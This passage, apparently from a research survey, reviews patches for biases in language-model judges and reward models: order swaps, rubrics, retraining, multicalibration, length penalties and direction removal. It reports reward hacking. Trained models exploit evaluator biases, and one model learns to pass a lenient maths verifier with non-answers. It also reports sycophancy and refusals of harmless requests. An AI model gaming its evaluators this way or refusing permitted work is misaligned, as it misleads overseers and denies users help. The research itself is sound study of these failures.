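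UrbanCars has two equally strong cues by design, which probably makes it unusually easy for a classifier to switch from one to the other. Li and colleagues also tested methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, where they had discovered that classifiers use a watermark to identify cardboard cartons. Every existing method they tried there increased reliance on at least one of three cues (watermark, texture and background), but mostly by less than a tenth. In one of the larger effects, after a patch for texture, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, a difference of only three images because ImageNet has 50 test images per class.

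### Prompt patches that help on one benchmark and hurt on another

The most detailed comparison for language-model judges is *Judging the Judges*, in which the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik tested nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt. The main results cover four patches: asking the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders, supplying a rubric with five criteria, telling the judge to reason step by step, and combining all three.

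Soumik ran them with five judges on two benchmarks. The 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench come with human verdicts. In each of the 200 pairs from LLMBar, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table shows how often each judge matched the benchmark's verdict.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, order swap | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, order swap | LLMBar, combined |
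|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.660 | 0.667 | 0.655 | 0.835 | 0.760 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.580 | 0.588 | 0.695 | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4o | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.657 | 0.734 | 0.623 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.650 | 0.680 | 0.695 | 0.665 | 0.600 | 0.535 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.710 | 0.800 | 0.785 | 0.810 |

Swapping the order raised every judge's score on MT-Bench and lowered every judge's score on LLMBar because a disagreement between the two calls counts as a tie. Apart from random variation between calls, the patch can change a verdict only by turning it into a tie.

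On MT-Bench, that often helps. The human verdict was a tie for 24% of the pairs, but with the plain prompt four of the five judges called a tie on only 3% or 4%. The swap raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's ties from 17 to 51, and enough of the new ones matched human ties to raise its agreement with the human verdicts by almost five points.

On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie is an error. The patched judge is right only when both of its calls are right, so it can't do better than either call alone. GPT-4o's fall from 0.734 to 0.623 corresponds to about 22 pairs on which it chose the better answer in one order but not the other.

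So the swap made the judges abstain on close calls, but it did not make them worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The two benchmarks score those abstentions differently. If a tie earned half a point, the LLMBar loss would disappear as long as the original call was right on half of the disputed pairs. Soumik rejects half credit, arguing that systems using a judge need a definite verdict. That is reasonable, but such a system shouldn't use a patch that produces ties. It could instead average the judge's confidence over the two orders, which would still pick a winner.

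The judges also had little position bias to correct. When two answers were identical, no judge favoured either position by more than 0.04, on a scale from −1 (always choosing the second answer) to 1 (always choosing the first). Reversing the order of the answers did change some verdicts, but about equally often in each direction.

The tie rule explains only part of the combined patch's effect on Llama 3.3, whose score rose 4.5 points on MT-Bench and fell 13 on LLMBar. The swap alone lowered its LLMBar score by 6.5 points. The rubric alone, which has no tie rule, lowered it by 8, perhaps because scoring five separate criteria gave the superficially attractive answer more chances to earn points. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised it to 0.705. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored higher on LLMBar with step-by-step reasoning alone (0.870) than with the combined patch (0.780), so combining the patches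 reduced the benefit of the most effective one.

Many of the smaller differences could be chance. In Soumik's tables, three of the MT-Bench gains are statistically significant under one test after correction for multiple comparisons. Two of them, Claude's and Flash's gains from the combined patch, are also significant under a second test. On LLMBar, four losses and one gain remain significant after correction. Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama lost ground with the swap, Llama also did so with the combined patch, and Claude gained from step-by-step reasoning.

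Soumik also measured how the patches changed other biases, using pairs of answers written to have the same content. The style score is the share of verdicts favouring the answer formatted in markdown (headers, bullet points and bold text) minus the share favouring plain prose. With the plain prompt, the score was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. People don't seem to share this preference. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators, one of them Soumik, chose markdown 57% of the time, while Claude chose it 83% of the time.

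The combined patch raised Claude's agreement with humans from 0.580 to 0.695, while its style score went from 0.68 to 0.73. The style bias clearly remained, but there is little evidence that the patch made it worse, because the score comes from 100 verdicts and reversing three of them would move it by 0.06. Step-by-step reasoning alone had reduced the style score to 0.49, so something else in the combined patch seems to have cancelled that improvement.

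The change in length preference is more convincing. Soumik compared 50 short answers with padded versions that were on average 2.8 times as long. Under the combined patch, the preference for the longer answer rose in four of the five judges.

| Judge | Length preference, plain | Length preference, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.28 |
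| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Three reversed verdicts could account for the changes in Llama and Flash. GPT-4o's change would require eight, and Claude went from slightly preferring brevity to slightly preferring padding. This may be partly because the rubric gives points for completeness. Gemini Pro, the only judge whose length preference fell, also became slightly worse at recognising when a longer answer was better. It had chosen the complete answer over a cut-off version in all 25 test pairs, but did so in 22 with the combined patch.

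Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and all five judges have since been superseded. Newer judges can have quite different biases, such as the bias against padding that Lukassen and colleagues found in their 2026 judges, so the numbers are a poor guide to any current model. The problem with the tie rule, however, does not depend on the model.

### Judges that learn to distrust a feature

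Some researchers report patches with few side effects. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, retrained judges to resist twelve biases at once, including preferences for long answers, citations, confident wording and flattery. To build their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, they added biases to pairs of answers that people had already compared. For most of the biases, a language model rewrote the pair so that only the worse answer had the preferred feature. The bias score is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after this change.

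To train the judges, they generated additional bad answers that contained subtle errors and strongly displayed one of the features. They also trained a control judge the same way but without this bias data. The results below are for judges based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The last four rows are general benchmarks for judges.

| Measure | Control judge | Judge trained with bias data |
|---|---|---|
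| Correct verdicts overturned by an added bias | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy on the original pairs | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy on the pairs with a bias added | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| RewardBench | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| JudgeBench | 53.4% | 49.7% |
| RMB | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| RM-Bench | 61.8% | 59.3% |

The patch roughly halved the bias score, and Zhou and colleagues describe general ability as largely preserved. That is fair, although scores fell on all four general benchmarks, including a drop of almost four points on JudgeBench. JudgeBench consists of difficult questions with unambiguous answers, so the judge may have become slightly worse at checking substance. Training a reward model on the bias data, from the same base, raised its scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench by more than three points each but lowered its JudgeBench score by four. With a different training objective, the same data raised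 the JudgeBench score by two points, so the loss is not inevitable.

The judge in the table was trained on one pair with an added bias for every four ordinary pairs. When Zhou and colleagues used equal numbers, its RMB score fell to 53.2%, more than eight points below the control, while the bias score was no better at 11.9%. This looks like overcorrection, since the extra training made the judge no more robust and reduced its ability to recognise quality.

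The training data covered the same twelve biases as the test, so the experiment measured the patch's effect on general accuracy but not on biases the patch did not target, such as those an automated search might find.

The table also shows that the retrained judge was right more often on pairs with an added bias (77.4%) than on the original pairs (72.1%), and both retrained reward models showed the same pattern. This is a warning sign, because a judge that had only learned to ignore citations or confident wording should do about equally well on both. The retrained judge may have learned the opposite bias. In the generated training answers, the suspect features always belonged to the worse answer, so a judge could do well by treating them as signs of a bad one. The bias score would not detect this, because it only counts verdicts that go from right to wrong when the worse answer has the feature.

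A more innocent explanation is that the rewritten pairs may have been easier than the originals, because Zhou and colleagues discarded those on which a strong model no longer agreed with the human verdict. Adding the features to the better answers instead would settle the question. If the retrained judge then did worse, that would show it had learned the opposite bias.

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) observed such a reversal directly in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. Without changing the judge, they trained a separate model to detect bias in its verdicts. When they trained this detector only on labels marking verdicts as biased or unbiased, it came to treat shorter answers as better. The mistake is easy to understand, because the correct answer in their length-bias data was always the short one, averaging 2 tokens against 139 for the wrong one.

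The final detector learns from written explanations as well as labels. It sends its own explanation to the judge, which can then revise its verdict. With an 8-billion-parameter detector, the average accuracy of eight judges rose by 37.2 percentage points on the length-bias test, 9.9 on a test where the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer, and 8.5 on a test of emotional tone. For position bias, the share of verdicts that stayed correct when the answers were swapped rose by 7.2 points.

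All four of these biases were in the detector's training data. Yang and colleagues also tested the detector on a new subject area and on a combination of two biases. It helped in both cases, but neither test included a bias it had not been trained on.

The length gains also seem too large to come from removing a bias alone. Llama 3.1 8B went from 20.2% to 92.0% on the pairs with a very short correct answer. It was right on both the ordinary and the short version of a pair only 44.0% of the time, so it was right on at most 52% of the ordinary pairs, where the two answers were of similar length. Removing a length bias should bring a judge back up to its ordinary accuracy, but this one scored at least 40 points higher. Either the detector was partly solving the problems for the judge, or it was still leading the judge to favour short answers.

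False alarms are another risk. The largest detector classified 82.8% of verdicts correctly on a test set in which half were biased. If only one verdict in ten were biased and the detector erred equally often on both kinds, about two-thirds of its warnings would be false. A judge can ignore a false warning, but each one could lead it to abandon a correct verdict.

### Correcting the scores instead of the judge

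Another approach adjusts the confidence a judge reports without changing its prompt or parameters. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, among pairs where a calibrated judge gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer the first answer 80% of the time.

A judge can be calibrated overall and still be biased. Suppose it gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred in every pair in a set, and the first answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. If people prefer the first answer in 70% of the pairs where it is longer and 90% of the pairs where it is shorter, the judge is exactly right on average, but it overrates longer first answers by 10 percentage points and underrates shorter ones by 10.

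Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out by requiring calibration in every group of a chosen collection at once. Let Y be 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise. Let f(X) be the judge's confidence in the first answer, and let g(X) be 1 for pairs in the group and 0 for the rest. The condition is that, for every group g and every band of confidence I,

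|E[(Y − f(X)) × g(X) × 1{f(X) is in I}]| ≤ α × τ_g

The left side is the average error in that group and band, weighted by how common they are. On the right, α is the tolerance, and τ_g is the square root of E[g(X) × f(X) × (1 − f(X))], which sets the scale of random variation for the group.

Standard algorithms look for a group that breaks this condition, shift the scores to fix it, and repeat. A shift for one group can make another group break the condition, as in the Whac-A-Mole experiments. But each substantial correction reduces the squared error of the predictions, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. When it does, every group in the collection meets the condition. This makes multicalibration the most direct answer to the worry that fixing one bias will bring out another, at least for biases that correspond to groups in the collection.

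Stradiotti and colleagues (2026), in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, applied the method to language-model judges and called the result CaLLM. It needs a set of answer pairs with human verdicts. It represents each pair by the judge's original confidence and the difference between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise their content and style. An algorithm then searches this representation for groups of pairs where the judge makes systematic errors, so nobody has to name the biases in advance.

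Their main theorem bounds the bias that can remain in a group that nobody named. The bound has three parts. The first comes from the tolerance α. The second multiplies the judge's error that the representation fails to capture by the group membership that it fails to capture. The third is also a product, and it depends on how well the algorithm can approximate the group and how much error is still visible in the representation. Because the last two parts are products, the bias can be small even if the representation doesn't reveal who belongs to the group, as long as it reveals where the judge goes wrong. If it reveals neither, the bias may survive, and Stradiotti and colleagues construct a case in which it does.

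Naming the group removes both products and leaves only the tolerance. The guarantee is then stronger for common groups than for rare ones. With α = 0.02 and a confidence of 50% throughout, the remaining bias is at most about 3 percentage points for a group with 10% of the pairs and 10 points for one with 1%.

The tests of CaLLM used one main judge and five datasets, and measured errors related to position, length and model family (whether an answer came from the judge's own family of models). Without being told about any of these factors, CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The largest reductions from any of four alternative methods, which included averaging over both answer orders and a statistical length correction, were 36%, 22% and 31%. Telling CaLLM about the factors reduced the errors further, by about a third on average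 for length.

CaLLM raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average and did not lower it on any dataset. A gain is expected if the corrected confidence is accurate, because CaLLM reverses a verdict only when that confidence crosses 50%, which makes the new verdict more likely to be right than the old one.

Of these patches, CaLLM has the best evidence about untargeted biases, because its basic form targeted none of the three biases. Stradiotti and colleagues also measured errors in random groups of pairs. But their definition of bias concerns averages, and they note that it does not establish whether a feature causes the judge's preference. If people in the calibration data prefer long answers because long answers tend to contain more, a multicalibrated judge will rightly be more confident in long answers, but it may also be more confident in an answer that is merely padded. The method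 also inherits any bias in the human verdicts.

Human verdicts are expensive, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to do without them. They had ten models judge one another's answers and used each judge's verdicts to compute Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses, as in chess. The ratings varied widely between judges, partly because some judges favoured their own answers and others marked their own down. UDA trains a small network to adjust how much each verdict changes the ratings, so that every judge's ratings move closer to the average across all ten judges.

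On 100 new prompts, UDA cut the spread between judges by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. Averaging the unadjusted scores of all ten judges gave a higher correlation, 0.89. UDA therefore makes more sense for a team that relies on a single judge than for one that can run all ten.

Zhang and colleagues concede that a well-calibrated judge may lose some accuracy, and that UDA could reinforce a bias shared by most of the judges. For example, suppose two judges overrate a model by 60 points and a third rates it correctly, so the average error is 40. If each judge moves halfway to the average, the first two overrate the model by 50 points and the third by 20, so the total error is still 120.

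They also tried a version of UDA without any information about the judge's own answers. It cut the spread between judges by 66%, slightly more than the full version, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, well below the unpatched judges' 0.651. This version was the better patch on the measure it was trained to improve, and only the comparison with human ratings showed that it was worse than no patch. The tests covered self-preference and disagreement between judges, but did not measure length, position or style bias separately.

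### From fixed cases to optimised outputs

Re-scoring the same cases is good evidence that a patch caused a change, provided nothing else changed. Soumik gave every version of a judge the same 400 MT-Bench pairs, so a difference that is significant in a suitable paired test most likely comes from the patch. The main exception is that some judges used model names that providers can redirect to newer versions at any time.

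Retraining needs more care, because the training itself changes the judge. Zhou and colleagues' retrained judge scored 79.7% on RewardBench, compared with 68.3% for the untrained model. But a control judge trained without the bias data scored 80.4%, so the improvement does not show a benefit from that data. Yang and colleagues' detector raises a similar problem, because it gives the judge both a warning about bias and a second model's reasoning about the answers.

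Fixed cases are much weaker evidence about outputs that a model has optimised against the judge. A bias score measures how often a feature changes the verdict in the test pairs, but the damage under optimisation also depends on how easily a model can produce the feature and how far it can exaggerate it. A model trained against the patched Claude judge could easily exploit the judge's style bias, which scored 0.73, by formatting every answer in markdown. Soumik's padded answers were about three times as long as the originals, so they are weak evidence about answers ten times as long.

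CaLLM's guarantee has the same gap because it applies only to pairs like those in the calibration set. As training changes the model's outputs, the calibration set becomes less representative of them, and restoring the guarantee would require human verdicts on the new outputs.

Testing on fixed cases can also make a patch look worse than it would be in training. On LLMBar, a tie from the order swap counts as an error. A developer who uses the same judge to collect preference data can instead drop the tied pairs, which loses some data but adds no false labels to the training set.

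## Reward models corrected for length and then optimised against

Most of the evidence on optimising models against patched evaluators comes from length corrections. In the central experiment, a strong length penalty shortened a small model's answers but made the model less accurate on factual questions. Other length corrections have raised quality on the measures their developers used, but few researchers have checked what else those corrections changed.

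### Why reward models favour long answers

People who compare two answers tend to pick the longer one, partly because it often contains more, and reward models learn from those choices. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on dialogue data in which the longer answer was preferred in 58% of pairs. Their standard reward model based on Gemma2-9B picked the preferred answer 81% of the time when that answer was longer, but 48% of the time when it was shorter, which is no better than guessing.

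A reward model compresses its whole assessment of an answer into one number. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), length survives this compression because it is easier to represent than subtler qualities such as conciseness.

In Zhao and colleagues' reward models, scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. Rewarding length is not entirely a mistake, because readers often want detail.

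### How the corrections work

The simplest correction is a length penalty. Singhal and colleagues tested one in 2023, and Park and colleagues (2024) built a similar penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO). A constant penalty per token corrects poorly for a bias that isn't proportional to length. Suppose the bias adds one point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of one point per 100 tokens then takes four points from a 400-token answer that had gained only one.

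Other methods separate length from quality inside the reward model. Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a small extra model to capture the effect of length, then discarded it before reinforcement learning. ODIN, from Chen and colleagues (2024), gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to track length and the other not to, and keeps only the second. Bu and colleagues (2025) put the length output back with a weight that depends on the prompt, so the reward model can still favour a long answer when a user requests a detailed essay.

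CausalRM, a newer method of this kind, divides the reward model's internal representation into a part that should determine quality and a part for spurious features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test in which the training data contained a spurious sycophantic prefix. The prefix lowered a standard reward model's score by 11.4 points on test data like its training data and by 5.8 points on other data. It lowered CausalRM's score by much less.

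A third approach estimates how scores vary with length and removes that effect. Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate the typical score of answers at each length and subtract it, without retraining anything. Zhao and colleagues' FiMi-RM trains a small network to predict the score from length alone, then retrains the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with those predictions.

The last approach removes a linear direction, and its main source is Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and computes the score from it. The researchers average the hidden states of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. They then replace each hidden state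 h with

h − α × (p · h) × p

where p · h measures how far h points along p. With α = 1, nothing along that direction remains. The method needs access to the reward model's internals, but it doesn't require retraining.

### What removing a direction changes

Fein and colleagues first tested the correction on fixed cases. They gave five reward models a choice between a correct and an incorrect solution to school maths problems. The correct solution was either concise (171 words on average) or a padded version of the same solution (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct one.

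| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, is biased towards longer answers. It can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems, but it picks the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution is padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias, towards shorter answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, which would make it a new failure created by an earlier fix. But Fein and colleagues had no versions of these models trained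 without the curation, so this is only a plausible inference.

The correction closed most of the gap in four of the models but made little difference to Skywork-Llama-8B. Hedging correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points before the correction and by close to zero afterwards. The correction reduced position bias substantially in DeBERTa but little or not at all in some of the other models.

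The correction did not work well on sycophancy or on a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For example, Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with a user's wrong suggestion on 37% of the questions from one benchmark that it could otherwise answer. Removing the direction for agreement cut this to 16%, but it also reduced useful agreement. Correct suggestions had helped on 57% of the questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, and afterwards they helped on 17%.

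Fein and colleagues report that their corrections for length, position and hedging did not significantly reduce quality. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction. Their statistical test only rules out losses of more than five points, about the difference between the first and fifth models on that benchmark's leaderboard, though the measured losses were much smaller.

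Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the scores. With all the corrections combined, Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy stayed at 85.4%, but the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers fell from 10.7 to 5.5. A developer who kept the same β would probably get much weaker optimisation.

On RewardBench2, the length correction also raised the correlation between length and score in AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.37 to 0.44. An increase makes sense for a model that gave lower scores to padded maths solutions, but on this broader set of answers its scores already rose with length. Whether the increase is a side effect depends on whether the longer answers there deserved their higher scores.

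### Two corrections under best-of-n selection

Lamparth and colleagues compared two corrections, Zeyu Huang and colleagues' fitted curve and the removal of a direction, when a reward model is used to select answers. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of the same five reward models selected the answer it scored highest before and after correction.

Across all the answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, a collection of everyday instructions, the fitted curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation reversed in all three Skywork models, and in three of the four newer models it was stronger than before.

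Both can be true because the overall correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose prompt A asks for a short explanation and prompt B for a longer one, and the reward model generally scores answers to B higher.

| Answer | Length in words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter | 100 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Prompt A, longer | 200 | 1.2 | −0.48 |
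| Prompt B, shorter | 300 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| Prompt B, longer | 400 | 3.2 | −0.16 |

A straight line fitted to all four original scores rises by 0.84 points per 100 words, mostly because the answers to B are longer and score higher than the answers to A. Subtracting that line brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero. But within each prompt, an extra 100 words originally added only 0.2 points. The correction subtracts 0.84, so the longer answer now scores 0.64 points lower than the shorter one. Best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so it would now pick the shorter answer every time.

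Subtracting the fitted curve left all five reward models giving higher scores to longer answers to the same maths problem. One likely reason is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the curve slopes downwards and subtracting it adds a bonus for length.

The next table gives the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval. The win rates, adjusted statistically for length, compare the answers that the corrected and uncorrected reward models selected, so a rate above 50% is an improvement.

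| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve | Correlation, direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

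Removing a direction improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B. Its within-prompt correlation moved almost to zero, as intended, but its selections got worse, and by more than they did under the fitted curve. Nobody measured any other features, so it is unclear whether the cause was overcorrection or bias substitution.

The fitted curve's two losses are small, and they show the correction failing to fix the problem it targets, which is different from moving a bias elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues also left the correction's strength at its default for every reward model. In their own experiments, Zeyu Huang and colleagues reported that length-adjusted win rates rose by about 7 to 9.5 points after DPO training on corrected scores.

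On the maths problems, removing a direction raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The fitted curve lowered the average to 61.2%, mostly because of a 3.6-point drop for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

Fein and colleagues report the same best-of-n results, and the two papers share three authors (Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer). The papers therefore describe one experiment and don't independently confirm each other. In that experiment, the team compared its own method with a competitor's.

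### Training against a length penalty

In the length-penalty experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers set the penalty at 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting, using different random seeds.

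They then asked the trained models 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. In the table, "discrimination" is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The last row measures sycophancy as the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones when a user pushed back.

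| Measure | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With a penalty of 8, confidence, discrimination and TriviaQA accuracy all changed significantly. The penalty was the cause, because all three stayed almost exactly at their pre-training levels in runs without a penalty that used the same reward model, prompts and number of training steps. With a penalty of 4, only the reduction in length was clearly significant.

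The gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Of the extra 19 points, 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues describe this result as overconfidence, which is accurate but slightly misleading because the main change was the drop in accuracy.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at a penalty of 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling error from using 1,000 questions would account for only about three percentage points in either direction, so the four training runs must have had quite different results.

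The control runs do not show how the penalty caused the harm. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which the reward model already scores low. Fein and colleagues' tests support the claim that reward models score hedging low. In at least 90% of cases on all four benchmarks, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged.

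But if the reward model marks hedging down so heavily, training without a penalty should also have raised confidence, and it didn't. Perhaps a reward for longer, more qualified answers offset the effect, as in the earlier example of the hedging model. The experiment did not measure how much the reward model favours confidence in the trained models' own answers, which would test this directly. In a test from *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, a Skywork reward model even scored confident wording lower, but the test used only two pairs of answers.

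This is harmful bias substitution under Lamparth and colleagues' definitions because confidence rose and accuracy fell. The definition doesn't require the rise in confidence to have caused the fall in accuracy, and a 4-point rise seems too small to explain a 15-point fall. The penalty may have exposed other flaws in the reward model. An independent audit that they cite found that the same model gives higher scores to made-up quotations and invented supporting details. Rewarding these seems at least as likely as rewarding confidence to teach a model to get facts wrong. The researchers also did not check whether the penalised models refused more questions, and refusals would count as wrong answers.

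The experiment is also an odd test of correcting length bias because there was little bias to correct. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit may have prevented a larger increase. A penalty of 4 was enough to reverse this increase. A penalty of 8 made answers much shorter than they were originally, and the damage became clear only at that level. The result is therefore better evidence against penalising length too strongly than against correcting a length bias at all.

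The link between length and sycophancy depends on how researchers measure sycophancy, which makes the lack of a clear change in it less surprising. In the Reddit data described earlier, responses that endorsed the poster were shorter, but the same models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on whether the poster was at fault had no reliable association with response length. By contrast, Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or flattery increased both. A length penalty could therefore plausibly either increase or reduce a model's sycophancy.

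### Whether the result extends to other models

The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The closest outside evidence comes from Miao and colleagues (2025), who used the same form of penalty with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalised models' win rate still declined late in training, and they began to refuse harmless requests out of excessive caution. This looks like a similar failure on a different feature. But Miao and colleagues only showed examples of the refusals and did not check whether a model trained without the penalty also produced them, so the refusals might have appeared anyway.

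Zhao and colleagues did make that comparison, though with different outcome measures. They had corrected and uncorrected reward models relabel 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained two models on the new labels with DPO. They measured each model's length-adjusted win rate against its starting version and its score on MT-Bench, which tests answers in multi-turn conversations.

| Model and reward model | Answer length in tokens | Win rate | MT-Bench |
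|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 254 | 58.6% | 4.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 227 | 57.7% | 4.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 174 | 62.2% | 4.82 |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 267 | 57.4% | 3.53 |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 250 | 57.8% | 3.84 |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 189 | 59.5% | 3.99 |

The length penalty made Qwen slightly worse and Gemma slightly better, but without error bars, either change could be due to chance. FiMi-RM shortened answers by about 30%, compared with 17% in the length-penalty experiment, and both quality scores rose for both models, so shorter answers are not necessarily worse. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure confidence or factual accuracy. In the length-penalty experiment, the problem appeared on TriviaQA but not on MMLU, so a good result on one or two general benchmarks can't rule it out.

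A larger model might have more robust factual knowledge, or it might be better at finding other things the reward model overrates. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger. A more informative version would use a reward model with a serious length bias, a penalty just strong enough to keep answers at their original length, and several larger models.

### The published record

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works, which cover corrections both to reward models and to methods such as DPO. In five of these works, true reward falls in at least one setting, usually as measured by a judge's preferences. Two of the five are the fitted curve and the removal of a direction, for which the only evidence of a fall comes from the best-of-n re-test.

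The other three cases concern older methods. Two balance the training data so that longer answers don't win more often. When Bu and colleagues tried this, a judge preferred the corrected model in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 45%. The corrected model's answers had shrunk from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125, so the correction had probably gone too far. The third is Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO, which at one setting lowered the win rate on a summarisation task from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues call this difference statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues calculate that it is significant.

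Twelve other works report that true reward rose but don't report enough about untargeted features to show whether another bias grew. Lamparth and colleagues say that the remaining 13 do not measure the correction's effect on the trained policy's true reward. Their table uses weaker wording for 12 of these, listing the effect as "not isolated", meaning the published comparisons don't separate the correction from other changes.

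This lack of evidence does not show that the corrections cause harm, and some of the reported gains are large. One method that adds artificial pairs to the reward model's training data raised a length-adjusted win rate from 19% to 37% while shortening answers, which might justify a modest increase in some other bias. Another method, CROME, is one of the few with published figures for a behaviour the correction did not target. Best-of-n selection with its reward model produced refusals of harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than selection with an uncorrected one. In a separate test with DPO training, CROME raised the win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%.

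Five out of 30 is not a failure rate either. A work counts among the five if it had bad results in even one setting, even when most of its results were good. On the other hand, researchers whose corrections failed everywhere may never have published them. Later attempts to reproduce a method can also mislead. Two teams found no benefit from ODIN, but in one case reinforcement learning left the model worse than before, so the training run itself may have failed.

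## Answer checkers made more lenient or hardened, then used in training

When a question has a definite answer, researchers can usually tell whether a rising score reflects real improvement by using a stronger checker to regrade the model's answers against the reference. The best-documented case of a patch backfiring in training involves such questions. Huang and colleagues made a mathematics verifier more lenient so that it would stop rejecting correct answers, and the model being trained learned to produce non-answers that the patched verifier accepted. Other researchers have hardened evaluators against responses that fool them, with more encouraging results.

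### A more lenient verifier for mathematics

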